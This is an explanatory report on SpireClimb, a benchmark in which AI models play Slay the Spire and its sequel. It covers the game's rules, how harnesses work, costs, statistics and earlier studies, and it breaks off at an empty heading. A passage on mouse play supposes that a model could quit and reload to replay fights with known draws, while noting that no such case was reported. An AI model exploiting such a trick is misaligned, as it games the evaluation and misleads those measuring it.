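# SpireClimb: Epoch AI's test of how well AI models play Slay the Spire

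## What Slay the Spire is and what Epoch AI tested

SpireClimb is a benchmark in which general-purpose AI models play the video game Slay the Spire and its sequel. The research group Epoch AI introduced it on October 14, 2026, in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, a report by Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the easiest setting. The best result at the hardest setting was 20%, from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Six months earlier, the leading models struggled to win at all, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

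The distance between 98% and 20% is mostly a matter of the game's difficulty settings, and those make sense only once the rules do.

### A run from the first floor to the last

Slay the Spire is a single-player card game by the American studio Mega Crit, which released it in full in January 2019 after a little over a year of public testing. The player picks one of four characters, each with its own pool of cards, and climbs a tower room by room, fighting monsters with a deck that starts small and weak. An attempt, from the first floor to victory or death, is called a run. A player who dies has to start a new run from the bottom, with the starting deck and a newly generated tower.

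The most detailed account of the rules in the research literature on the game comes from Zelnia (2023), in *Exploring Different Deck Building Algorithms in Slay the Spire*, a student project at the University of Edinburgh. The starting deck has 10 to 12 cards, depending on the character. The tower has three acts, and each act is a map of branching paths through about 16 floors, with one room per floor. The player picks a path knowing what kind of room lies at most points along it, though the map leaves some rooms unmarked. The rooms are of these kinds:

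- Ordinary fights pay gold, sometimes a potion (a single-use item), and the chance to add one of three random cards to the deck.
- Elites are harder fights that the player can often steer around. They also pay a relic, an item with a permanent effect for the rest of the run, such as one extra energy every turn.
- Shops sell cards, relics and potions, and for a fee will remove a card from the deck.
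- Rest sites offer a choice between recovering 30% of health and permanently upgrading one card.
- Treasure rooms, halfway up each act, hold a relic.
- Events are short scenes in which the player chooses between options with some mix of bonus and penalty.

Each act ends with a boss, which the game picks at random from three candidates, and the floor before the boss is a rest site. In *Orak* (2025), an earlier set of video-game tests for language models, the final boss of an ordinary run is on floor 50.

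Damage carries over from one fight to the next. A player who wins a fight but takes avoidable damage is worse off some rooms later, typically because they have to heal at a rest site instead of upgrading a card.

### One turn of combat

In a fight, the player and the enemies take turns. Each turn the player gets three energy and draws five cards, spends the energy to play cards, and discards the rest. When the draw pile runs out, the game shuffles the discard pile into a new draw pile. An icon above each enemy shows what it will do next, including the exact damage of an attack.

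The Ironclad, the character that most research on the game uses, starts with ten cards: five Strikes, four Defends and one Bash. A Strike uses one energy and deals 6 damage. A Defend uses one energy and gives 5 block, which absorbs damage until the player's next turn. Bash uses two energy, deals 8 damage and leaves the enemy Vulnerable for two turns, so attacks on it deal 50% more damage.

Say the opening hand is Bash, two Strikes and two Defends, and the one enemy has 44 health and is about to attack for 11. Four sensible ways to spend the three energy are:

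| Cards played | Damage dealt | Health lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bash, then Strike | 17 | 11 |
| Two Strikes, one Defend | 12 | 6 |
| Bash, then Defend | 8 | 6 |
| One Strike, two Defends | 6 | 1 |

Playing Bash and then Strike lets the enemy's whole attack through, but the player wins before the enemy acts again and loses only 11 health in total. The two cards deal 17 damage and leave the enemy Vulnerable, so each Strike deals 9 on the next turn. Because the deck has only ten cards, the next hand must be the other five, which are three Strikes and two Defends. The three Strikes deal 27 damage, bringing the total to exactly the 44 needed to win.

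Playing carefully, with one Strike and two Defends every turn, takes eight turns. If the enemy hit for 11 each time and the player kept drawing Defends, the player would lose 7 health in total, and caution would be the better choice. But many enemies grow stronger during a fight. If this one's attack rose by 3 a turn, the careful player would lose 1 health, then 4, then 7. After three turns, the careful player would be worse off than the reckless one, and the enemy would still have 26 health. The icon shows only the enemy's next move, so choosing well depends on knowing how this monster behaves later.

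### One card reward

After an early fight, the game offers three cards, two of which are worth considering. Twin Strike takes one energy and hits twice for 5 damage each time, which makes it much better than Strike. Demon Form takes three energy, the whole turn's supply, and does nothing on the turn the player plays it. From then on, it adds 2 Strength at the start of every turn, and each point of Strength adds 1 damage to every hit.

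A rough calculation shows the difference, assuming the player always has enough Strikes in hand and spends all remaining energy on them. If the player draws Twin Strike every turn, it and two Strikes deal 22 damage a turn. If the player instead draws Demon Form on the first turn and plays it, that turn deals no damage, but three Strikes then deal 24 on the second turn, 30 on the third, 36 on the fourth and so on.

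| | With Twin Strike | With Demon Form |
|---|---|---|
| Total damage after 2 turns | 44 | 24 |
| After 4 turns | 88 | 90 |
| After 10 turns | 220 | 432 |
| Turn on which the total passes 800 | 37th | 15th |

Against the 44-health enemy from before, Twin Strike wins on the second turn. Demon Form wins on the third, after a first turn with no block. Most early fights are about that short, and a player who takes Demon Form on floor 2 may well die on floor 8 holding it. Against a boss with 800 health, which the original game does have, the Twin Strike deck is hopeless. (Fifteen turns is probably too slow there as well. A deck that wins needs more than one card of this sort, and a way of staying alive while they build up.)

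Players' advice reflects the same tension. Zelnia cites a popular strategy guide that treats Demon Form as a card to build a deck around and a top priority in the second and third acts, but recommends it in the first act only to players who can manage with a dead card in their deck. Zelnia also cites a guide for the highest difficulty that tells players to deal with the next elite or boss first and to look afterwards for cards whose effects grow. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a program trained to play the sequel, describes the same problem in that game, where beating the final bosses calls for damage that keeps growing during a fight, and the deck that can do this is often very different from the deck that does well early.

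A player can take both cards over time, but each added card makes the others harder to draw. A given card has a one-in-two chance of being in the opening hand with a ten-card deck, one in four with twenty cards and one in eight with forty. Anthony Giovannetti, one of the game's two developers, recommends staying under 20 cards for this reason in *How to Come Out On Top in Slay the Spire* (2019). Players may also refuse all three cards, and good players often do. Zelnia reports an analysis by Trojanowski and Andresson in which winning runs had about half as many cards per floor reached as losing ones. Part of that gap may exist because the ten starting cards raise the ratio more in a run that ends on floor 8 than in one that reaches floor 50.

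### Ascension levels

The game's difficulty settings are called Ascension levels. New players start at A0, which has no added handicaps. Each level from A1 to A20 adds a handicap and keeps all the earlier ones. Winning at one level unlocks the next.

Hermit Gamer's *Slay the Spire Ascension Guide* lists the handicaps added at each level. A1 puts about 60% more elites on the map. A2, A3 and A4 raise the damage of ordinary enemies, elites and bosses, respectively. From A5, the player recovers only 75% of missing health after a boss instead of all of it, and from A6, the player starts every run with 10% of their health missing. A7 makes ordinary enemies tougher. Higher levels add similar handicaps and also raise shop prices. A20 keeps the 19 earlier handicaps and adds a second boss at the end of the third act, according to TheGamer's guide to that level.

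Most of these changes are small, but the combat example shows how much they can matter. If the enemy attacks for 12 instead of 11, the player loses 2 health on the careful turn instead of 1. If the enemy has 46 health instead of 44, the two-turn kill falls 2 points short, and the enemy attacks again for full damage because the player has used all their energy on Strikes. A line of play that was right at A0 can be a serious mistake a few levels up, and the player then starts the next room with less health.

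### The Heart

A player wins an ordinary run by beating the boss of the third act. The original game also has a hidden fourth act, with a final boss called the Heart. To win at SpireClimb's hardest setting, a model must beat the Heart at A20.

Human players first have to unlock the fourth act by finishing the third with three different characters, the Ironclad, the Silent and the Defect, according to High Ground Gaming's *Slay the Spire Corrupt Heart Guide*. After that, the player must collect three keys in every run that is to reach the Heart, and must hold all of them before the boss of the third act, as CBR notes. Shacknews' *How to unlock Act 4 in Slay the Spire* gives the places to find them. Each has a price:

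- The Ruby Key comes from choosing "Recall" at a rest site, which uses up a chance to heal or upgrade.
- The Sapphire Key lies in a treasure chest, and taking it means leaving a relic behind.
- The Emerald Key is the reward for beating a marked elite, which is stronger than a normal one and may stand on a path the player would rather avoid.

Collecting the keys can ruin a run that was going well. PC Gamer's *Slay the Spire's final-final boss is an absolute jerkbag* is a first-hand account by a player who was winning comfortably at A10 without the keys, dropped to A1 to try the Heart, and found it painfully hard even to get there.

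The fourth act is short, with a single path and two fights, first against a pair of elites called Spire Shield and Spire Spear and then against the Heart. sts-guide's *Act 4*, part of a fan-made guide, puts the Heart's health at about 800 and lists damage that grows during the fight as the first thing a deck needs. The Heart also hurts the player a little for every card played, so a deck that wins by playing many low-energy cards struggles here, though it works well against most enemies. The player also has little time to build up strength. Attack of the Fanboy's *How to Beat The Heart in Slay the Spire* describes deaths on the third turn and losses with decks that had easily beaten the third act's bosses.

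At A20, a winning run ends with two bosses in a row, then the pair of elites, then the Heart, and the player has to beat all of them with one deck.

### Hidden information and luck

The player can see the cards in hand, the map, the enemies' next moves and which cards remain in the draw pile. The player cannot see the order of the draw pile, the coming encounters and rewards, or the random part of the enemies' later behaviour. Chen and colleagues give this list of hidden information for the sequel, but it essentially applies to the original too. A chess program can work out exactly which positions follow from a move, whereas in Slay the Spire the result of a move can depend on the hidden order of the draw pile.

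A number called the seed determines all of these random events in a run. Two players with the same seed who make the same choices will see the same run, so seeds are useful for fair comparisons. A player who could read the seed would know every draw in advance, so serious tests of AI programs hide it from the programs.

Luck affects a run from the first hand. With the Ironclad's starting deck, one opening hand in 42 contains no Defend, so the player can't block the enemy's attack that turn. A run contains hundreds of draws, dozens of card offers and three or more bosses, and a player can make the better choice each time and still face a boss their deck is poorly suited to fight. Chen and colleagues point out that a run can also succeed after poor decisions, so the result of a single run is weak evidence of how well someone played. Losses are also concentrated in a small part of the run, which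 makes it harder to learn from them. Chen and colleagues report that for one trained program playing the sequel at A0, the third-act boss accounted for 7% of decisions and 59% of losses, although the cause of such a loss may be a card taken on the second floor.

Luck does not decide most runs on the hardest setting. In *Amber Eye*, the developer 8e9f reports building a program that plays the Ironclad without access to the seed and won 90 of 100 runs at A20 with the Heart. If those 100 runs are typical, unavoidable bad luck accounts for a loss in at most about one run in ten with that character, and probably fewer, since the program presumably makes mistakes. A model that wins 20% of its runs therefore loses most of its games for some other reason.

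### The sequel

Slay the Spire 2 went on sale in early access on March 5, 2026, which means the studio sells it unfinished and keeps changing it. Results on one version may therefore not hold on the next. Chen and colleagues cite sales of 3 million copies in the first week and an outside estimate of about 7.9 million by November. The game appeals for SpireClimb because it is new, so models have had far less chance to read about it during training than about the original.

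Someone who knows the first game can play the second right away. Runs still have three acts and about 50 floors, and energy, block and announced attacks work as before. The Ironclad, the Silent and the Defect return with partly new card sets, and the game launched with two new characters, the Necrobinder and the Regent. A sixth character, the Fool, arrived in November, after Epoch AI's report. Each act now comes in two versions with different enemies and bosses, and opens with an Ancient, a figure who heals the player and offers a choice of powerful relics. Chen and colleagues counted about 800 decisions in a typical run with the Defect, about 85% of them in combat.

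The sequel has ten Ascension levels, compared with twenty in the original, but All Things How notes that each level combines more changes. PCGamesN's *All Ascension levels in Slay the Spire 2* describes cuts to healing and gold, a curse in the starting deck and fewer rest sites, followed by enemies that are harder to kill and hit harder. A10, the highest level in the version that Epoch AI tested, adds a second boss, as A20 does in the original. Beating both bosses wins the run, with no keys to collect and no Heart to fight afterwards. For this reason, Mantell and Stewart call the sequel's hardest setting easier than the original's.

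### Epoch AI

Epoch AI studies how fast AI is advancing and what drives it. It publishes data on chips, data centres and computing power, and maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A November issue of its newsletter, by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), covers topics from chip imports by country to an experiment in which a freely downloadable model built working attacks on the Firefox browser.

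Epoch AI also designs its own tests. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast episode with two of its staff, discusses two of them. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved research questions in mathematics, and MirrorCode is a set of long programming tasks made with the evaluation group METR. SpireClimb belongs to a smaller line of work on games. Benjamin Ou is a benchmarking researcher who studies how difficult games can measure what AI can do, according to Epoch AI's page on him. He and Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, published an earlier test in July 2026 on the board game Earthborne Rangers. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, played 30 games and did not improve with practice.

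## How SpireClimb has a model play

In SpireClimb, a model sees the game much as a person does, but through screenshots. It decides on a move and clicks the card, button or map room it wants. Operating a program this way is called computer use, and the software that sends the model screenshots and carries out its clicks is called a harness. Mantell and Stewart stress that the model has to click the right things and play for long stretches without help, so presumably nobody corrects a bad click or rescues a stuck run.

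When playing the sequel, the model can also consult the game's wiki, according to *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (Chen and Xie, 2026). A game wiki typically lists what each card does and how each monster behaves from turn to turn, beyond the one move the game announces. Chen and Xie, of the University of Waterloo, trained small programs to play the sequel and also tested some frontier models.

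### What counts as a win

To win at the hardest settings, a model must kill the Heart in the original game (A20) or beat both final bosses in the sequel (A10). Chen and colleagues don't say that a win at A0 requires killing the Heart, which suggests that beating the third act's boss is enough.

A win rate gives no partial credit, so a run that ends one turn short of killing the Heart counts the same as one that ends on the second floor.

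Epoch AI ran its tests on version 0.107.1 of the sequel, and Mega Crit has changed the game since. Chen and colleagues ran their own program on versions 0.111.0 and 0.113.1, so their results are for a slightly different game than SpireClimb's. Chen and Xie used version 0.107.1, which makes their tests easier to compare with Epoch AI's.

### What the published accounts leave open

Epoch AI has a page on the benchmark's methodology and data, but the accounts of SpireClimb by Mantell and Stewart, Chen and Xie, and Chen and colleagues leave out much of the protocol. Chen and Xie also ran a text-based test on the sequel and describe its protocol in detail. The table compares that protocol with what the three accounts report about SpireClimb.

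| | SpireClimb | Chen and Xie's text test |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Screenshots | A written description of the game's state |
| How it acts | Clicks on the screen | Picks from a numbered list of legal moves |
| Outside help | The game wiki, in the sequel | None |
| Memory between moves | Not given | A short note and the last four action notes |
| Characters | Not given | All five, with up to five runs each |
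| Seeds | Not given | Drawn at random before the first run |
| Runs per model | Not given | Up to 25, with a rule for stopping early |
| After a misclick | Not given | Cannot happen |
| After a stall | Not given | Run ended, in the one case reported |
| Cost of a run | Not given | Roughly $20 for GPT-6 Astra |

Some of these gaps matter more than others. If the models played different characters or seeds, that could explain part of the difference between their scores. The rule for stalls could matter too, because a slow model that hits a time limit may look weak. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), a study of AI coding agents, found that 22 of 81 runs cancelled at the time limit had already produced code that solved the task. But a Slay the Spire run cut off on floor 40 is unfinished, so whoever scores the test has to count it as a loss or leave it out.

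Leaving out unfinished runs can also skew the results toward losses, because losses end earlier than wins. If a tester starts 25 runs at once and stops after a few hours, the finished ones will be mostly losses, even for a good player. To avoid this, Chen and Xie judged runs in the order they started and stopped counting at the first unfinished one.

### Playing by mouse

Playing Bash and then a Strike, as in the previous section's example fight, takes about five clicks: two for each card (the card, then its target) and one for the button that ends the turn. After each card, the rest of the hand slides over to close the gap, so a spot that held a Strike in the last screenshot may now hold a Defend.

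The game has no undo. Suppose the model plays Bash and then mistakenly plays a Defend instead of a Strike. It deals 8 damage that turn instead of 17, and the three Strikes it had planned for the next turn leave the enemy with 9 health. The fight usually goes to a third turn, and the player loses 17 health instead of 11.

Misreading the screen can do the same damage. A model can read a 6 as an 8, or overlook a small icon that shows an enemy is about to get stronger. It can also miss information that is hidden by default. A relic's text appears only when the pointer rests on its icon, and the contents of the draw pile are in a separate view, so a model that doesn't check them plays without that information.

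Chen and Xie estimate that a winning A10 run of the sequel takes about 750 decisions. If a model got one decision in a thousand wrong, it would finish 47% of such runs without a mistake. If it got one in a hundred wrong, it would do so about once in 1,900 runs.

Most reading and clicking errors don't lose a run, though. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at A0, so these errors can't have lost it more than a few per cent of those runs. At A20 they probably cause more losses. A loss there may come from a bad plan or from a good plan badly carried out, and the win rate doesn't show which. Logs of individual runs would help, but Chen and Xie note that Epoch AI's published data don't link to any.

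With a mouse and access to the whole screen, a model can also use the menus, so it could in principle use a trick that human players call save and load. Chen and colleagues describe how it works in the original game. A player who quits in the middle of a fight and then continues returns to the start of that fight, with the same random outcomes. The player now knows which cards are coming in the first turns, and can repeat the trick until the fight goes well. A model could do this to undo a misclick or try a different line of play. The three accounts don't mention whether SpireClimb's harness blocks the trick, and they report no case of a model using it.

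### Playing from text

Most programs that play the original game use Communication Mod, an add-on that sends them the state of the game and takes commands back, as Chen and colleagues note. These programs don't read the screen, and several earlier tests of language models also worked from text.

Chen and Xie's version for the sequel lets a model read a description of the game state, choose a numbered action and store a note. The description covers everything a player could see, including the enemies' next moves, the cards in the draw pile but not their order, and the effects of each card and relic, so the model doesn't have to look them up. The model can't misclick, choose an illegal move, or quit and reload.

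The harness also plays small parts of the game itself. It collects gold, moves on whenever there is only one option, and handles one minigame by a fixed rule. This removes some chances for the model to make a mistake, though it is unlikely to win a run.

Text interfaces introduce their own errors. In Chen and Xie's interface, some energy icons in card descriptions appear as file paths, a defect they know about. The map is harder to convey in text. A person can see at a glance that one path has two rest sites and another has three elites, but a model working from text has to trace the paths through a description of rooms and connections. Whoever writes the interface decides what goes into that description, so a mistake there affects every run, while a misread screenshot affects only one.

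So a text test measures how well a model chooses among moves that someone else has laid out, while a screen test also measures how well it reads the picture, finds the right information and hits the right spot. A high score on a screen test is more impressive, but a low one is harder to interpret. Using the screen fits Epoch AI's interest in computer-based work, which Mantell and Stewart give as a reason to care about the results.

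GPT-6 Astra lost all 11 of its runs in Chen and Xie's text test, at a difficulty where it wins 35% of its runs on SpireClimb. Playing from text removes many sources of error, but the model had no wiki in that test and very little memory.

### Fitting a long run into limited memory

A language model's context is the most text it can take in at once. Models read text as tokens, each a word or part of one. In Chen and Xie's test, a typical request to GPT-6 Astra was about 10,400 tokens long, and a run took a median of 395 requests. A harness that kept every request in context would have accumulated about 4 million tokens by the end of a median-length run, and more in a run that finished the game.

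Chen and Xie solved this by discarding nearly all of the record of earlier play. Each request contains only the current state, a strategic note of up to 1,200 characters that the model updates, and the notes on its last four actions. On floor 30, for example, the request includes the model's whole deck. It includes the reason for taking a card on floor 5 only if the model wrote that reason in its strategic note and hasn't since deleted it to make room.

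Other harnesses shorten the older part of the conversation, or drop old screenshots while keeping the model's comments on them. SpireClimb must do something similar, unless its models can fit the screenshots from an entire run in their context. The method could matter a great deal, as the ARC-AGI-3 results below show.

### What a run costs

Chen and Xie spent about $70 an hour in total on GPT-6 Astra with eight runs going at once. The median run took 2.2 hours of model time and so cost roughly $19. All of these runs lost, and a winning run would take longer.

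Playing from the screen can take much more time and many more tokens than that, since a move may need several clicks and the model has to be sent each new picture. Chen and Xie also tried playing from screenshots, but stopped after eight runs because each used about 5,000 credits on OpenAI's Codex, an agent that can operate a computer. Neither figure is an estimate of Epoch AI's costs, which depend on its own harness and settings, but they help explain why a test of this kind might have tens of runs per model while a test of a small trained program has thousands.

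### How far a harness can move a score

The clearest measurement of a harness's effect comes from a different test, ARC-AGI-3. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, compares two harnesses with the same model.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

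| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
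| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

ARC Prize's headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gain ranges from about 36 points at the maximum setting to about 80 points at the low setting.

The harness also affects how much reasoning the games seem to require. With the Standard harness, a model at maximum effort scores more than three times as much as at low effort, but with the Provider Adapter, effort barely matters. I think this is because the model spent much of its thinking under the Standard harness repeating reasoning it had already done. Consistent with this, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast on the combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved.

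ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models when all of them get the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Models could rank differently under the two, and the accounts of SpireClimb don't make clear which one its harness resembles.

Losing its earlier reasoning should hurt a model less in Slay the Spire than in ARC-AGI-3. Slay the Spire's rules are public, and most of what a player needs for the next move is on the screen or one click away: the deck, relics, health and map. A person who took over someone else's run on floor 30 could play on fairly well. They wouldn't know some things, such as what an enemy did on earlier turns or which boss the previous player was saving a potion for, but they wouldn't have to discover how the game works.

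Harness changes have still made a large difference in the sequel. Chen and colleagues cite a project called DemoEvolve, which used human demonstrations to improve a language model's harness step by step. On seeds kept apart for testing, the average floor the model reached with the Ironclad at A0 rose from 18 to 29.

Results from coding point the other way. Arjmandi gave the same 80 programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 under two harnesses, one from the model's own developer and one neutral, and did the same with GPT-5.5. The average score changed by about one point for each model, although with so few tasks the true difference could be several points. With its developer's harness, Opus scored 9 points lower on tasks from software repositories and 24 points higher on contest problems, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average. Arjmandi chose to split the tasks this way after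 seeing the data, so the pattern needs a new test.

The closest thing to a second harness for SpireClimb is a small trial by Chen and Xie, in which the model played from screenshots. On November 8, 2026, they had Codex play the sequel with GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. The game version, difficulty and wiki access matched Epoch AI's test. The model played as the Defect and lost all eight runs. A player with a true win rate of 35% would lose eight in a row only about 3% of the time, so bad luck is possible but not the most likely explanation. The Defect may suit the model worse than the characters Epoch AI used, or Codex may be a worse harness for this game. Chen and Xie recorded no seeds, and Codex removed the screenshots from its session history, so they treat the result as unverified and leave it out of their statistics.

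## What language models could do before October 2026

The first studies of language models in Slay the Spire tested much less than a full run. In 2024, Bateni and Whitehead had models play a simplified version of the game. *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers* (Xiao and Yang, 2024) used the real game, but only the boss fights of its first two acts. It tested whether a game studio could use a language model to estimate how hard its enemies are, which required many attempts at the same fight.

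Xiao and Yang tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which read the state of the game as text and always played the Ironclad. With a deck about as strong as a human player would have at that point, the models won fewer than 5% of the fights. Xiao and Yang therefore gave them a stronger deck, which raised the average win rate to 65%, and had each version of each model fight every boss 20 times.

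Even with the good deck, some versions played very badly. GPT-3.5, when it had to name a card without reasoning first, finished the first act's boss fights with 8.7 health on average (counting a death as zero), compared with 12.7 for a program that played cards at random. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning finished with 36.7, slightly ahead of a program with hand-written rules at 32.4. So GPT-4 could play out a turn reasonably well with a deck it hadn't built.

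In the first act, GPT-4's remaining health closely matched human win rates, with a correlation of 0.871. But the act has only three bosses, and a random guess would put them in the right order one time in six.

### Stopped by the first boss

*Orak* let the model make more of the decisions. The model chose which cards to play in combat and which to take as rewards, while simple rules determined the path, event choices and potion use. Each model played the Ironclad at A0 three times, from text input and always on the same seed.

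A run scored one point per floor cleared and 50/3 points per boss beaten, so a full win was worth 100. The bosses are on floors 16, 33 and 50. With only three runs per model, the published averages and standard deviations are enough to work out where each run ended:

| Model | Average score | Floors on which the three runs ended |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.9 | 16, 38, 38 |
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 16, 16, 33 |
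| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.9 | 16, 16, 29 |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 8, 16, 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 16, 16, 16 |
| o3-mini | 15.0 | 16, 16, 16 |

Twelve of these 18 runs ended at the first act's boss. Five small open-weight models never cleared a floor. In an informal trial at A1, Claude played the Ironclad, sometimes mixed up the rules, and died to the first boss, Hexaghost.

Three human novices averaged 52.9 points in *Orak*, about the same as Gemini. A different seed might have changed the models' ranking. Each run also had a limit of 200 steps, which is low for a game with hundreds of decisions. Gemini's two best runs may have ended on the same floor because of a hard fight there or because they ran out of steps.

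*Orak* also tested adding a screenshot to the text. Gemini's score fell from 51.9 to 26.2 and Claude's from 15.0 to 9.7, while GPT-4o's stayed the same. With three runs each, the drops could be due to chance. *Orak*'s explanation is that screenshots often leave out what cards and relics do, so they add clutter but little information.

### Playing from the screen in 2025

The early test most like SpireClimb is in *Rethinking Agent Design* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The agent saw only screenshots, acted only with the mouse, and had to make every decision in the run on its own. Its instructions told it nothing about the game, not even its name.

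The agent used GPT-4o and learned the controls by trial and error. It tried a click or a drag, checked whether the screen had changed, and kept the actions that had an effect. It then joined these into longer sequences, which it saved and reused. Dragging an attack card onto a monster was one of the hardest to learn. A separate image model marked the objects on the screen, so the agent didn't have to consider every pixel as a place to click.

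This agent cleared 13 floors at A0 and died before reaching the first boss. Without the saved sequences, GPT-4o cleared one floor, or eight when given hints about the goal and the controls. With the hints, only 51% of its actions changed anything on the screen, compared with 99% for the agent that had learned the controls itself. Du and colleagues gave each agent three runs but published one figure per agent, apparently from a single run.

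The other models in the test, Claude 3.7 and UI-TARS-1.5, cleared one floor each, with or without hints. UI-TARS, which was trained specifically to operate computers, could follow the game and state its intended next move, but it often clicked in the wrong place. So in early 2025, most models failed this test before strategy mattered much. In *SAG-Agent* (2025), a later agent of the same general kind also lost its character to a monster, at step 210.

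### Claude and the sequel in March 2026

*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) describes a one-evening experiment on the newly released sequel that cost about $100 in model use. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 played from a text description of the game and could write notes for later runs.

The models first played four runs as the Necrobinder, one of the new characters, and never beat the first act's boss. The Necrobinder has a skeletal companion called Osty, whose health absorbs damage that gets past the player's block. One starting card deals extra damage equal to Osty's health, so cards that strengthen Osty help with both defence and attack. The models received this explanation in plain English every turn but still treated Osty as a minor concern.

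Opus then played the Ironclad, whose cards and effects are largely familiar from the original game, and reached the second act's boss. This boss, a giant sandworm, starts a countdown at 4 and puts six cards into the player's deck that each add one turn to the countdown. The game only hints at what happens at zero. Opus reasoned that it didn't know what the countdown did, let it run out to see, and died.

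Some mistakes were unrelated to new rules. The models kept refusing card rewards to keep the deck small. This is good advice for a deck that already works, and the game's developer gives it, but a player who follows it in the first act has to fight the boss with the starting Strikes and Defends. After refusing a reward, a model would also return to the reward screen throughout the run, mistake the same offer for a new one and open it again.

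The notes helped in some cases and hurt in others. Opus recorded enemies' attack patterns accurately. Sonnet wrote about relics it owned at the time, and Opus later read those notes and treated the relics as its own.

The Ironclad run went better than the Necrobinder runs, but it was only one run, and Sonnet had played some of the others. The experiment is more useful as a description of particular mistakes than as a measure of either model's skill.

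### AgenticSTS and its five layers

*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group AGI-Eval had tested five model configurations on the sequel at A0 by May 2026. None won a run, and the best one died on floor 33. The paper also cites a 16% win rate for human players at A0, which Mega Crit calculated from 240 million runs.

Cheng and colleagues built their own harness and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro play the Silent at A0 from text. Gemini made a median of 67 larger decisions per run, while fixed code or a smaller model handled roughly 500 minor ones, such as which enemy to target.

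Like Chen and Xie's harness, this one writes each request from scratch instead of sending the model a growing record of the run. A request can draw on five layers of information:

- The first layer holds fixed instructions about the model's role and how to answer.
- The second is a template for the type of decision, such as combat or choosing a path, with the format for legal actions.
- The third contains facts about the game, such as what the relevant cards, relics and enemies do.
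- The fourth contains summaries of earlier runs, filed by character, Ascension level, act and type of enemy.
- The fifth contains strategic skills. These are short written guides, and each has a condition that determines when the harness includes it. A guide to boss fights, for example, would appear only when one is relevant.

Because the layers are separate, a researcher can remove one and see what happens to the results. Cheng and colleagues tested five combinations, with ten runs each:

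| What the model had | Wins in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt with fewer hints, no summaries or skills | 3 |
| Full prompt, no summaries or skills | 4 |
| Full prompt and hand-written skills | 6 |
| Full prompt and skills filled in from templates | 6 |
| Full prompt, hand-written skills and summaries | 6 |

The main result is that wins rose from three to six with strategic skills. The summaries of earlier runs did not change the number of wins.

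### Why six wins against three is weak evidence

If the skills had no effect, the same nine of these 20 runs would have ended in victory either way, and the difference between the two groups would depend only on which runs happened to fall in each. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

There are 167,960 ways to divide nine wins and eleven losses into two groups of ten. The wins split as follows:

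| Wins in the two groups | Share of all the ways |
|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 63% |
| 6 and 3 | 30% |
| 7 and 2 | 6.4% |
| 8 and 1 | 0.5% |
| 9 and 0 | 0.01% |

A split of 6 to 3 or worse would come up by chance 37% of the time, which is the p of about 0.37 that Cheng and colleagues report. Researchers usually want a p below 0.05 before they rule out chance. With nine wins in total, even a split of 7 to 2 would have given a p above 0.05.

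The comparison is also unfair because the group with three wins had a different prompt as well as no skills. The fair comparison is between the two groups with the full prompt, which won four runs without skills and six with them. The same test gives a p of about 0.66 for that difference. Combining all the groups gives 18 wins in 30 runs with skills and 7 in 20 without, for a p of about 0.15. That is stronger evidence, but still not enough to show that skills help, and it again mixes groups with different prompts.

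The skills may well help, but the results are compatible with both a large improvement and none. The 95% interval for the true win rate is 11% to 60% for three wins in ten runs and 31% to 83% for six. If skills raised the win rate from 30% to 60%, a study would need a little over 40 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would need nearly 100 per group if the rise were from 40% to 60%. Cheng and colleagues call the result directional and do not claim statistical significance.

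Their results give better evidence that the harness as a whole matters. They also ran two publicly available agents, STS2MCP and CharTyr, with the same Gemini model, character and difficulty. Each agent lost all five of its runs. Together they won none of ten, while the researchers' own harness won six of ten, a difference with a p-value of about 0.01.

Both of these agents send the model the record of the run so far with every request. The largest request reached about 500,000 tokens, compared with about 5,000 for a typical request in *AgenticSTS*. The test doesn't show that the long record caused the losses, because the agents also differed from *AgenticSTS* in other ways. CharTyr often submitted invalid actions and died around floor 6, and neither agent set how much reasoning the model should do.

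Cheng and colleagues also let the agent climb the difficulty levels, moving up after each win and retrying after each loss. When it could update its summaries and skills between runs, it got as far as attempting A6 to A8. Attempting A8 requires a win at A7, so by July 2026 a language model was winning some runs well above the easiest setting. Because the agent could retry after a loss, these results don't give a win rate at any of those levels.

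### Which results can go on one line

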